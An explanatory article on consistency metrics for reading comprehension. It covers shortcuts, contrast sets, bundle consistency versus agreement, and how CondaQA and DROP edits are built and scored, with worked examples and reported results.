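# Consistency metrics for reading comprehension: scoring models on sets of logically related questions

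## What is a consistency metric for reading comprehension, and why is accuracy not enough?

In natural language processing, reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a passage of text. Researchers use it to test how well a language model understands text, and they usually report accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. A consistency metric instead scores the model's answers to a small set of related items together, such as one passage in two wordings, or a passage and a copy edited to reverse what happened. A model that understands the passage should get the whole set right, but one that got an item right for some accidental reason will often get a related one wrong.

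### The task and its usual score

A reading-comprehension item has a passage, a question and a gold answer, which is the answer the benchmark counts as correct. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a widely used dataset, contains more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia articles, and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. According to one geology passage, finding the "key bed" may help determine whether a fault is a normal fault or a thrust fault. The question is what helps determine this, and the gold answer is "the key bed".

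Much of the work on consistency uses the simplest format, a question answered "Yes" or "No", sometimes with "Don't know" as a third option. CondaQA (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022), a dataset about negation, consists almost entirely of such questions. Other datasets use multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank or free-text questions.

Accuracy is the fraction of items answered correctly. It treats each item in isolation, so a model with 80 right answers out of 100 scores 80%, regardless of which 80 it got right or how it reached them. Most of the problems with accuracy come from ignoring how the model reached its answers.

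### Shortcuts and annotation artifacts

Ho, Meissner and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading*, use the geology question to show how little understanding a test question can require. The question repeats the passage's phrase about normal and thrust faults almost word for word, so a program can nearly find the answer by picking the sentence that shares the most words with the question, without any understanding of faults. Such a program uses a shortcut, a rule that gives correct answers on a test set without the ability the test was meant to measure. Shortcuts also occur outside language. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe image classifiers that recognise cows on grassland but not at the beach, because they relied on grass as a sign of a cow.

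The rest of this section's definitions use an invented example. The passage reads: "The east wing of the museum did not open on Monday. The west wing opened at nine." The question is "Could visitors walk through the east wing on Monday?", and the gold answer is "No". Suppose a model answers "No" whenever the word "not" appears in the passage or question, and "Yes" otherwise. It answers "No" here and scores full marks. A model that worked out that nobody can walk through a closed wing would give the same answer.

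The rule becomes a problem when it works across a whole dataset rather than on one lucky item, and the habits of the people who write the items can cause this. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) gave such patterns their name in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. They studied a related task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote sentences to fit each label. Given a scene of a woman selling bamboo sticks and asked for a contradiction, one worker wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks". Adding a "not" is a quick way to contradict something, and enough workers did it that negation words became a clue to the label.

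The museum dataset could have the same problem. Suppose that its question writers, given a passage with a "not" in it, mostly ask about whatever failed to happen, so that 90 of every 100 such questions have the gold answer "No". The rule then scores 90% on them. Proofreading the questions one at a time will not reveal the skew, because each item is sound and the skew is in the sample as a whole. Gururangan and colleagues stress the same point about their own data, where an artifact does not make any particular example incorrect. A fresh test set written by the same people in the same way will not reveal the skew either, because it will have the same skew. More generally, Geirhos and colleagues note that test data resembling the training data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, and only data that differ in some systematic way can.

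The concern that models can score well without understanding the text also applies to newer models. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models on items with all the nouns deleted or the words shuffled, and measured how much accuracy remained. They considered two possible explanations for any accuracy that remained: cues left in the text, such as negation words, and exposure to the benchmark during training.

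### Four versions of one passage

Changing the passage while keeping the question the same exposes the "not" rule. CondaQA does this with three edits. A paraphrase edit rewords the negated statement without changing its meaning, so the gold answer stays the same. A scope edit changes which part of the statement the negation applies to, which may change the gold answer. An affirmative edit removes or reverses the negation. The table below applies all three edits to the museum passage, with the same question about the east wing.

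| Version | Passage | Gold answer | Answer by the "not" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The east wing did not open on Monday. The west wing opened at nine. | No | No (right) |
| Paraphrase edit | The east wing stayed shut on Monday. The west wing opened at nine. | No | Yes (wrong) |
| Scope edit | The west wing did not open on Monday. The east wing opened at nine. | Yes | No (wrong) |
| Affirmative edit | The east wing opened at nine on Monday, and so did the west wing. | Yes | Yes (right) |

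On the original passage alone, a model that follows the rule can't be distinguished from one that understands the passage. Of the four versions, the rule is right on every one where the word "not" and the answer "No" go together, and wrong on every one where an edit has separated them.

The rule would have scored perfectly on a set containing only the original and the affirmative edit, because removing the "not" also flips the answer. The paraphrase and the scope edit expose the rule. The paraphrase drops the negation cue (the word, affix or phrase that expresses the negation) without changing the facts, while the scope edit changes the facts and keeps the cue.

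Passing all four would not prove much by itself either. A slightly longer rule, "answer 'No' if 'east wing' comes just before 'did not' or 'stayed shut'", gets every row right but would fail on a fifth wording. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* about their contrast sets, which are groups of small edits that usually change the gold answer. Failing such a set shows that a model has the task wrong, but a model that passes may still have it wrong.

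### Bundle consistency and agreement

A set of related items that researchers score together is a bundle; papers also call it a contrast set, a group or a family. Bundle consistency is the share of bundles in which the model answers every item correctly. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, define it in a form equivalent to this:

$$\text{bundle consistency} = \frac{|\{B \in \mathcal{B} : y_p(x) = y(x) \text{ for every } x \in B\}|}{|\mathcal{B}|}$$

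Here $\mathcal{B}$ is the collection of all bundles, $x$ is an item in a bundle $B$, $y_p(x)$ is the model's answer to it and $y(x)$ is the gold answer. The "not" rule answers two of the four museum items correctly, for 50% accuracy, but scores zero on the bundle because there is no partial credit.

Agreement measures how often a model gives matching answers to items that should have the same answer, whether or not those answers are correct. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) computes it over pairs of wordings. The model is given several wordings of one fact with the last word missing, such as "Seinfeld premiered on" and "Seinfeld originally aired on", and the metric counts the pairs that produce compatible completions. With $n$ wordings there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so four wordings give six pairs.

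To see how the scores come apart, take a bundle of four paraphrases of the original museum passage, in which the east wing "did not open", "stayed shut", "remained closed" and "never opened its doors". The gold answer is "No" for all four. Here are four possible models:

| Model | Answers to the four wordings | Accuracy | Agreement | Passes the bundle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | No, No, No, No | 4/4 | 6/6 | Yes |
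| Always "Yes" | Yes, Yes, Yes, Yes | 0/4 | 6/6 | No |
| Trips on the last wording | No, No, No, Yes | 3/4 | 3/6 | No |
| The "not" rule | No, Yes, Yes, Yes | 1/4 | 3/6 | No |

The model that always answers "Yes" has perfect agreement but is wrong every time. Similarly, Elazar and colleagues include a baseline that gives the most common answer whatever the wording, so it necessarily gets full marks for agreement. They therefore measure correctness separately and add a third score that gives credit only when every wording produces the right answer. This score is all-or-nothing, like bundle consistency.

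The model that gets only the last wording wrong is right three times out of four and still fails the bundle. It would have passed a bundle of just the first two wordings, so scores depend on bundle size, and those from bundles of two and four are not directly comparable. Agreement is 3/6 for both this model and the "not" rule, although the model is right three times as often.

A model can have high accuracy on both the original items and their edited versions and still answer inconsistently. *BECEL*, a benchmark for the consistency of language models (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2022), describes such a case. Ten items each have a second version that should receive the same answer. A model gets eight of the originals and eight of the second versions right, but its mistakes fall on different items in the two sets. Accuracy is 80% both times, yet the model's answers clash in four of the ten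 pairs, and only six pairs are entirely correct. If the mistakes had fallen on the same two items, accuracy would still have been 80%, but no answers would have clashed and eight pairs would have been correct.

### What the items in a bundle have to do with each other

The relation between questions determines which combinations of answers are contradictory. Two yes/no questions have four possible pairs of answers, and each relation rules out different pairs.

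If the items mean the same, they need the same answer, and "Yes" with "No" is a contradiction in either order.

If one question is the exact negation of the other, giving both the same answer is a contradiction. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, illustrates this with the questions "Is an albatross an organism?" and "Is an albatross not an organism?". Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so a model that answers yes to both must be wrong on one, and we can detect this without a gold answer. However, a model that answers no to the first and yes to the second passes this check even though both answers are wrong.

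Edits to a passage seldom produce such exact opposites. Moving a negation from one wing of the museum to the other flips the answer to a question about the east wing, but would not change the answer to one about the museum's founding date. CondaQA's crowd workers therefore had to answer every question afresh for each edited passage. Even an exact negation can leave the answer unchanged. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) allows the answer "Cannot be determined", which remains correct when the question is negated, because a passage that does not establish whether something happened also does not establish whether it failed to happen.

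The relation can also run in one direction only. If all the wings stayed shut, the east wing stayed shut, so a model that answers "Yes" to "Did all the wings stay shut?" must also answer "Yes" to "Did the east wing stay shut?" to be consistent. If it answers "No" to the first question, either answer to the second is consistent, since the west wing alone may have opened. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) writes the requirement as $(p \to q) \land p \Rightarrow q$: if $p$ implies $q$ and the model accepts $p$, it must accept $q$. Of the four possible answer pairs, only "Yes" followed by "No" breaks this rule. A model that always answers "No" to the first question can never fail the check, so implication is a weaker check than the other two unless the gold answers are also used.

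One bundle can mix relations. Each family in Gu and Chen's benchmark has a base question and four rewrites, three that keep the answer and one that reverses it, and a single wrong answer fails the family. Their sample family says that rain makes the ground wet and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The "not" rule correctly answers the base question ("Yes"), "Is the ground not wet?" ("No"), and a rewording that contains no negation. It gets two versions wrong: the double negative, which asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet, and the one that states the rain rule backwards, as "if the ground is not wet, then it is not raining". It therefore fails the family despite answering three of the five questions correctly.

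### Other meanings of "consistency"

Johnson and Marasović call the term "consistency" overloaded, and a survey by Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), *Consistency in Language Models*, found no commonly agreed definition. Jang and colleagues provide a useful taxonomy in BECEL. They define consistency as a model's ability to make decisions that do not contradict its own beliefs, meaning whatever it treats as true, and divide it into semantic, logical and factual consistency.

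Semantic consistency is giving the same answer to texts with the same meaning. Logical consistency is respecting some logical property, and comes in four forms:

- negational: opposite texts receive different answers;
- symmetric: swapping the two input texts changes nothing;
- transitive: if X leads to Y and Y to Z, then X leads to Z;
- additive: if two texts each receive a label, the two joined together receive it too.

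Factual consistency is not contradicting the given context or common facts, and it is the closest of the three to plain correctness.

BECEL tests only semantic and negational consistency on yes/no reading comprehension. Symmetry does not apply, because the question depends on the passage and the two cannot be swapped. For both types, Jang and colleagues count how often a model's answers to two versions of an item match, or fail to match, without checking whether either answer is correct. Their scores are therefore agreement metrics. Bundle consistency uses the same relations between items but also requires every answer to match the gold answer.

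Some researchers use "consistency" to mean how little a model's output varies when given the same prompt several times. A figure of "60% consistency" may refer to the share of question bundles answered entirely correctly, the share of answer pairs that match, or the agreement between repeated runs of a single question. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

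## How are contrast sets built and scored?

A contrast set is a group of related items built around one existing test item. Gardner and colleagues proposed that a dataset's creators, after building it in the usual way, choose some items from its test set and edit each by hand into a few close variants, most of which have a different gold answer from the original. They did this for ten existing datasets, including ones for reading comprehension, sentiment analysis, image reasoning and grammatical parsing.

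### Editing around a pivot

The editors start from an item called the pivot and change as little of it as they can, because a small edit preserves any accidental cues in the pivot. A model that relies on those cues will tend to repeat its old answer after the correct answer has changed.

Gardner and colleagues explain this with a picture. Imagine every possible item as a point on a map, with similar items close together and each point coloured by its gold answer. This colouring is what they call the decision boundary, and a model's answers amount to a colouring of its own. An ordinary test set compares the two at scattered points. If the dataset has gaps, so that all the points come from a few regions, a very crude colouring can match at every one of them. A contrast set compares the two at several points close to a single pivot, where the true colour changes. Formally, the local decision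 boundary around a pivot $x$ is the set

$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

where $x'$ is a nearby item, $y'$ is its gold answer, $d$ measures the distance between two items and $\varepsilon$ is a small radius. A contrast set is any sample from this set. For text, Gardner and colleagues leave $d$ to expert judgement, so in practice an edit is "close" if somebody who knows the dataset well thinks it is.

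One example comes from DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a Wikipedia passage. In one passage, the Spanish regain Bahia and Breda from the Dutch in the spring of 1625 and repulse the English at Cadiz in the autumn, so if the question is which came first, Bahia or Cadiz, the answer is Bahia. The editors had noticed that events in DROP's questions usually follow the order of the paragraph, so a model could do well by picking whichever event comes first in the text. They changed the second date to "In winter the year earlier", which makes Cadiz the answer, and kept the sentence order. A model that uses the shortcut gets the pivot right and the edited version wrong.

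The editors also reversed the meaning of DROP questions, for instance by changing "shortest" to "longest", and added reasoning steps. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, reprint an example of an added step. The passage lists auction prices for paintings by Basquiat. The original question is how much more the 2007 sale raised than the 2008 sale, and the answer is \$1,077,500 (\$14.6 million less \$13,522,500). The edited question compares the 2016 sale, at \$57.3 million, with the 2007 and 2008 sales combined, and the answer becomes \$29,177,500.

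Three of the other datasets also test reading, and each called for its own kind of edit:

- Quoref tests whether a model can work out whom or what a phrase refers to. In one passage, secret agent Matt Helm must "stop the sinister Tung-Tze, armed with spy gadgets", and the question is who has the gadgets. Inserting "even though he is" before "armed" moves the answer from Helm to Tung-Tze.
- ROPES requires applying a cause described in one text to a new situation. An editor might change a hormone that makes plants grow into one that makes them stop growing.
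- BoolQ consists of yes/no questions that people typed into Google. "Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series?" becomes "Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series?", and the answer goes from no to yes.

Contrast sets are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody alters until a model changes its answer even though the gold answer has stayed the same. Contrast-set editors do nearly the reverse: they change the gold answer, and they do it without watching any model. Gardner and colleagues keep models out because an editor who sees a model's outputs will drift towards that model's particular weaknesses. They do allow a look at its answers to a handful of trial edits, to decide which phenomena are worth the time. (The creators of DROP and Quoref had already used models to filter out questions that were too easy, so the pivots from those two datasets are not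 entirely free of this influence.)

Gardner and colleagues also recommend that the dataset's creators write the edits themselves rather than hire crowd workers, since the creators know best what ability the dataset is meant to test. Most edits took only one to three minutes, or roughly 17 to 50 hours per thousand. Three people made and checked the 947 DROP edits in about 16 hours, while two people spent about 65 hours on 974 edits for ROPES. Ideally, contrast sets would come out with the dataset, before anyone has built models for it. Gardner and colleagues released all ten of theirs later, which they accept as second best.

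### Scoring

Gardner and colleagues score contrast sets by bundle consistency, which they call contrast consistency, and they count the pivot as one of the items.

For DROP, Quoref and ROPES, where answers are free text, an answer counts as correct if its F1 score is above 0.8. F1 measures word overlap with the gold answer. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the gold answer) and recall (the share of the gold answer's words that the model gave). If the gold answer is "Matt Helm" and the model answers "Helm", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The model would fail the whole bundle, though most people would say it got the question right.

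For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues took a model at or near the best available in 2020, trained it on the original training data, and tested it on both the original test set and the edited items. The column for edited items leaves out the pivots, but bundle consistency includes them.

| Dataset | Model | Edits / bundles | Mean items per bundle, with pivot | Unit of the two scores | Original test set | Edited items | Bundle consistency (%) |
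|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | MTMSN | 947 / 623 | 2.5 | F1 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | XLNet-QA | 700 / 415 | 2.7 | F1 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa | 974 / 974 | 2.0 | exact match | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | RoBERTa | 339 / 70 | 5.8 | accuracy | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |

Scores fell by at least 15 points on all four. On DROP, Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 edits by type. MTMSN scored lowest on edits that changed the order of events (F1 of 47.3) and highest on edits that added a reasoning step (67.5), as one would expect from a model that relies on paragraph order, although only 25 of the 100 edits changed the order.

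To check whether the edited items were harder or badly written, Gardner and colleagues answered at least 100 pivots and one edit of each, with nobody answering items they had written. They did this for only two of the four reading datasets. On ROPES, human scores fell from 76.0 to 73.0, while the model's fell by 15.2 points. On Quoref, human scores fell from 95.2 to 88.4, while the model's fell by 15.1 points. Gardner and colleagues call the human scores comparable, which seems fair for ROPES but a bit generous for Quoref, where people lost almost half as many points as the model. The Matt Helm item suggests one reason, since "armed with spy gadgets" could already describe Tung-Tze in the original sentence. With around 100 items, though, a good part of the 6.8-point difference could be chance.

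Some of the 25.7-point fall on DROP may come from which questions the editors chose, because the 2020 comparison sets the edited questions against the whole test set. Gill and colleagues later found that GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had an F1 of 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP test questions but only 61.7 on a small sample of unedited pivots, the original versions of questions to which Gardner and colleagues' editors had added a reasoning step. They could not find out why these pivots were harder. Consistency avoids this problem because it involves no comparison with the rest of the test set, but harder pivots would lower it too.

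Gardner and colleagues warn that the results are not directly comparable across datasets, so the last column of the table, where BoolQ scores highest and ROPES lowest, is not a reliable ranking of how close each dataset is to being solved. One clear reason is bundle size. A model that gets 80% of items right, with independent errors, would pass 64% of two-item bundles but only 26% of six-item bundles. BoolQ's bundles have nearly six items on average and ROPES's have two, so the BoolQ model faced a much stricter test, yet it scored more than three times as high. Other differences favored the BoolQ model. A guess on a yes/no question is right about half the time, while a guess at a phrase is almost never right. The ROPES model also got fewer than half of the original questions right, which leaves little room for high consistency whatever the bundle size. Relative consistency tries to account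 for accuracy by comparing a model with equally accurate ones whose correct answers fall at random.

The scores also depend on how researchers present the items, which was rarely an issue with the models of 2020. Gill and colleagues gave chat models all the versions of a CondaQA passage in a single conversation, then repeated the test with a separate conversation for each version. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, had similar accuracy on the original passages in both set-ups (78.8% in the single conversation and 77.8% in separate ones), but its bundle consistency was 48.5% in the single conversation and 36.2% in separate ones. A model that is given two versions together can probably use the differences between them. Consistency figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable if the papers used different set-ups.

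Newer models still make many mistakes on the DROP contrast set. Gill and colleagues tested o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025, and found an F1 of 84.3 on the original questions and a consistency of 53.5%. Llama-3.3-70B had an F1 of 70.9 and a consistency of 35.5%. That consistency is slightly below MTMSN's in 2020, although MTMSN was trained on DROP and Llama had only three examples in its prompt. Both o3-mini and Llama-3.3-70B are now well behind the best available models.

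### Why failure is more informative than success

Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". As with the museum bundle, a model can pass without having learned the task, because there are far more possible edits than anyone could write and label. Bundle consistency is therefore an upper bound on the share of pivots whose whole neighbourhood the model handles correctly. If MTMSN passes 39% of the DROP bundles, that share is at most 39%, and adding more edits around the same pivots could lower the figure but not raise it.

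To keep the bound tight, they draw the pivots from the ordinary test set and keep contrast sets out of the training data, where a model could learn new shortcuts from the editors' habits. They also point out that ordinary test sets give only an upper bound too, which is a reason to prefer the lower of the two.

Gardner and colleagues found an especially clear example of an informative failure in grammatical parsing, where a program has to decide which word a phrase belongs with. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs with "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs with "demanded". They wrote 150 such pairs. A type of parser that scores 95.7% on a standard benchmark got both sentences right in only 17.3% of the pairs. Since each sentence has only two plausible attachments, this low score means that the parser almost never changed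 its choice when the phrase changed. They doubt that an ordinary test set would have exposed this, because any particular sequence such as "demanded talks with" is so rare.

This scoring assumes that the gold answers are right. An ambiguous or mislabelled edit makes a good model fail, and under the all-correct rule, one bad item makes it fail the whole bundle. This is a modest problem when experts write a few hundred edits, but a serious one when a program writes them.

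### Edits written by programs and language models

Gardner and colleagues thought that automatic methods could handle paraphrases and other easy edits. They were doubtful about edits that change the answer, since writing those usually takes a system that can already do the task. Early automatic contrast sets for reading comprehension avoided this difficulty by using programs to replace the answer in the passage with another entity, as *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (2023) recounts. Other researchers break a question into steps and edit the steps with a program.

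Language models can now do the replacement more smoothly. *COFFEQA* (2026) prompts a model to swap the original answer for a chosen new one, fix any grammar that depends on it, and leave everything else unchanged, then uses the results as training data. As a test, an edit like this would detect a model that answers from memory and ignores the passage, but not one that finds the answer by matching words between question and passage, because the matching words don't change and the new answer is in the same place as the old one.

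Language models can also attempt the freer edits that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand. Lin (2025), in *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write 3,000 edits in 90 minutes for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which Gururangan and colleagues had found annotation artifacts. The model ELECTRA-small scored 89.0% on the original test set and 83.2% on the edits. Lin checked a random 10% of the edits by hand, judged their quality high, and chose not to check the rest automatically. But Lin gives no error rate for the checked edits, and wrong labels on just 3% of all the edits could explain about half of the 5.8-point drop.

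Gill and colleagues did the most careful study of using a language model to build contrast sets for reading comprehension. They had GPT-4-Turbo write new questions and edits for passages from CondaQA and DROP, and one author judged whether each followed the original guidelines. When they used the instructions written for crowd workers as prompts, none of the 16 scope edits in the first trial was valid. They eventually succeeded by breaking the job into steps. The model first identifies what the passage negates, then writes a question whose answer is that thing, and then rewrites the sentence so that the answer changes while the negation cue stays. It generates several candidates, and further calls to the model filter out bad ones. After ten rounds of prompt changes, 88.6% of scope edits were valid in a sample of 114. Paraphrase edits reached 96.5% and affirmative edits 98.2%, but only 72.8%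 of the CondaQA questions were valid, and only 65.0% of the DROP edits that add a reasoning step.

These rates compound within a bundle. A CondaQA bundle is sound only if its question and all three edits are valid. If failures were independent, only about 61% of bundles would be sound, so without further checking about four in ten would contain something that could cause a perfect reader to fail.

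One careful author may also not be a reliable judge. Gill and colleagues asked 16 natural language processing researchers to assess a sample of generated and human-written items without knowing which was which. Each row of the table is based on about 30 items.

| Type of item | Generated: valid according to the author (%) | Generated: valid according to the researchers (%) | Human-written: valid according to the researchers (%) |
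|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA paraphrase edit | 90.3 | 77.4 | 64.5 |
| CondaQA scope edit | 87.1 | 64.5 | 61.3 |
| CondaQA affirmative edit | 93.5 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| CondaQA question | 77.4 | 64.5 | 58.1 |
| DROP added-step edit | 53.1 | 78.1 | 84.4 |
| DROP question | 84.4 | 81.2 | 78.1 |

The researchers were stricter than the author in five of the six rows and much more lenient in the other. They also rejected more than a third of the human-written paraphrase and scope edits from a published benchmark. Gill and colleagues think those edits are mostly fine, and that the crowd workers who wrote them read the definitions more loosely and added some flair. Because judgments of validity depend a good deal on the judge, Gill and colleagues added a check that doesn't rely on anyone's reading of the guidelines. Before testing any models, they paid 59 crowd workers to answer the generated questions,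 three to a question, and kept only the questions on which at least two agreed.

*Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this checking. It compared the verdicts of 15 models with those of 90 people on whether a generated edit had changed the gold label, using news topics, film reviews and sentence pairs. Even the best judge's estimate of how many labels had changed was off by 22.78 points on average. The best judges were models unrelated to the one that wrote the edits and with no extra training on the dataset. Extra training made a model better at the task but worse at judging edits, possibly because an imperfect edit often leaves a text that fits neither label well. The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because agreement between the people was only moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement).

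Using two judges gives only limited assurance that an edit is correct. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of methods for detecting concepts inside language models, kept a machine-written edit only if two models both accepted it. Agreement between the judges ranged from a kappa of 0.06 to 0.55. One accepted 88% to 97% of the control edits, while the other accepted 44% to 72% and often rejected simple synonym swaps. The researchers describe acceptance by both as a filter rather than proof that an edit is correct.

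People who rechecked machine-made edits in other fields judged roughly nine in ten to be sound. In *RePair* (2026), annotators found that 92.5% of 800 edited image-and-caption pairs were valid contrasts, after automatic selection had already removed the weaker ones. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), GPT-4o-mini altered the reasoning of scientific papers. Annotators judged 88% of the changes to the underlying logic correct, but agreed less on whether the rewritten text was correct.

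Templates avoid some of these problems, because the label comes from the template. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes 163 pairs of comments in mixed Hindi and English, generated from templates for a classifier of misogyny. In many of the pairs, one comment uses a slur against a woman and the other condemns the same slur. Two of the paper's simple models had the same accuracy, 76.7%, but got both comments right in 62.6% and 52.8% of the pairs. (Accuracy also covers 90 neutral comments that belong to no pair, which accounts for some of the difference.) As evidence that the labels are right, the paper reports a perfect score from a frontier language model that it calls the "author model", which is weak support if that model helped write the comments.

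Even a generated contrast set with valid edits may be a poor substitute for a human-written one. When Gill and colleagues ran five models on the checked items, most of them found the generated versions easier. GPT-4o passed 60% of the generated DROP bundles and 34% of the human-written ones. On CondaQA the order of the models changed as well: Llama-3.3-70B had the highest bundle consistency on the human-written bundles (51.2%) and the lowest on the generated ones (36.4%). The generated set had only 44 complete bundles, so that 15-point gap is six or seven bundles, too few to be confident about the exact order of the models. The difference in difficulty is better supported, since it appears on both datasets and for most of the models. Gill and colleagues suspect that the generated questions follow regular patterns and vary less than human ones. The human questions were also longer, averaging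 27 words against 18.

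## How does CondaQA measure paraphrase, scope and affirmative consistency?

Gardner and colleagues added small contrast sets to existing datasets. CondaQA, which Ravichander and colleagues published in December 2022, included edited passages from the start. Crowd workers wrote three edited versions of every passage, in the training data as well as the test set, and every edit concerns a negation. Earlier tests of negation had mostly used the word "not", whereas CondaQA has 219 different negation cues across 14,182 question-passage pairs.

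### From a Wikipedia passage to four versions

Ravichander and colleagues searched a July 2021 copy of English Wikipedia for passages containing negation cues, using published lists that they extended. Some cues are phrases, such as "in the absence of". Others are single words, such as "nobody" or "lest", or words with a negative affix, such as "illegal" and "involuntarily". Each worker chose one of ten passages, partly because some passages are very hard to edit. Reversing the negation in a passage about Gödel's incompleteness theorems, for example, would leave little of the subject.

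The worker then made the paraphrase, scope and affirmative edits, changing the rest of the passage where necessary to keep it coherent. For the paraphrase edit, one worker changed "not homogeneous" to "heterogeneous", and another changed "uncommon" to "rare". One scope edit replaced "until" with "once" in a sentence about an emperor who could not use his powers until he came of age, so that he lost his powers at that age instead of gaining them. Another swapped "Sunni" and "Shia" in a sentence about which scholars trust which narrators.

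Next, the worker wrote at least three questions about what the negated statement implies. These questions are harder to answer by matching words, since the answer is usually not in the passage. One passage says that Galen promoted bloodletting, "then unknown in Rome", and the question is whether doctors in Rome would regularly have done it. The answer is "No", because people can't perform a complicated procedure that they don't know. On average, 52% of the words in a CondaQA question also appear in its passage, compared with 63% for SQuAD.

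The answer to a question about a negation is often "Yes". Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CondaQA* shows a passage in which first-time drug offenders "rarely serve jail time". The question is whether a drug addict caught with marijuana might go to jail, and the gold answer is "Yes", because "rarely" means it is still possible. A model that treats a negation as a sign that the answer is "No" would get this wrong.

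Finally, the worker answered each question for all four versions. An answer could be a phrase from the question or the passage, but 97% of the answers in the test set are "Yes", "No" or "Don't know". The work took 36 people about seven months. They had all passed an exam on the instructions, and the researchers gave them more than 15 rounds of feedback.

### One question, four gold answers

*Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (Rezaei and Blanco, 2025) reprints a CondaQA item about a university where 33% of the faculty belong to certain learned academies. The passage says this is the highest share in the country "with the exception of" Rockefeller University. The question is whether most of the faculty at any school other than Rockefeller are members of the National Academy of Science or Engineering.

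| Version | What the edit does | What follows | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | No school except Rockefeller has more than 33% | No |
| Paraphrase edit | Replaces "with the exception of" with "other than" | The same | No |
| Scope edit | 33% of the faculty are *not* members | About two thirds of this faculty are members | Yes |
| Affirmative edit | Replaces "with the exception of" with "including" | No school at all has more than 33% | No |

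The scope edit changes the answer. The affirmative edit doesn't, although it changes the facts, since Rockefeller is no longer an exception. Affirmative edits usually do change the answer. Across the dataset, they change it for 77.7% of questions, and scope edits change it for 70.6%. In a more typical affirmative edit, the question is whether the writers could have tailored a part to the film actor Joe Pesci's on-screen charisma in the hope that he would take it. The gold answer is "No" if the passage says that he had not been famous before the film, and "Yes" if it says that he had.

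A strict reader could object to the "Yes" in the Rockefeller item. The 33% covers both members of the National Academy and fellows of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. After the scope edit, two thirds of the faculty belong to at least one of the two, but most of them could be fellows of the American Academy only, so "Don't know" is a defensible answer.

### Which items count toward the scores

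To remove questions like that, Ravichander and colleagues had five people answer every item in the development and test sets, and kept an item only if at least four of them gave the same answer. This rule removed most items whose answer was "Don't know", so they checked the removed ones by hand and restored those that were sound. In all, they discarded 1,160 items from the test set and 270 from the development set. They did not filter the training data.

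The filtering removes about a third of the questions from the consistency scores. The test set has 7,240 items, and adding back the 1,160 discarded ones gives 8,400, which is exactly 700 passages with three questions each and four versions of every passage. So the test set started with 2,100 questions. Consistency is scored only on questions that kept all four versions, which leaves 1,402 questions (5,608 items). A question is excluded even if only one version of its passage was unclear.

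Accuracy uses all 7,240 items, while consistency uses a slightly different set that includes only questions where people agreed on every version. The consistency set is therefore probably a little easier.

The researchers also checked whether a model could detect the edits from the passage alone. They trained BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, to classify each passage as an original or one of the three kinds of edit. It was right 34.4% of the time, compared with 25.65% for always choosing the most common kind, and most of the improvement came from spotting affirmative edits, which lack the negation cue. Edited passages were also about as predictable to an early GPT model as the originals, so there was little sign of unnatural wording.

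### The four scores

For each of the 1,402 bundles, let $c_o$ be 1 if the model answers the question correctly for the original passage and 0 if it doesn't. Let $c_p$, $c_s$ and $c_a$ be the same for the paraphrase, scope and affirmative edits. Ravichander and colleagues calculate one score over all four versions:

$$\text{bundle consistency} = \frac{1}{1402}\sum c_o\, c_p\, c_s\, c_a$$

They calculate three more over pairs, each made of the original and one edit:

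$$\text{paraphrase} = \frac{1}{1402}\sum c_o\, c_p \qquad \text{scope} = \frac{1}{1402}\sum c_o\, c_s \qquad \text{affirmative} = \frac{1}{1402}\sum c_o\, c_a$$

CondaQA calls consistency across the full bundle question-level consistency, and consistency between the original passage and one edit edit-level consistency. In the Rockefeller bundle, a model that always answers "No" would be right on the original, the paraphrase edit and the affirmative edit, but wrong on the scope edit. It would therefore pass the paraphrase and affirmative pairs and fail the scope pair and the full bundle.

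Since $c_o$ is in every product, a wrong answer on the original passage makes all four scores zero for that bundle. So no edit-level score can exceed the model's accuracy on the original passages, and bundle consistency can't exceed the lowest of the three edit-level scores. The edit-level scores are mainly useful for showing which kind of edit a model fails on.

### What a model scores by always answering "No"

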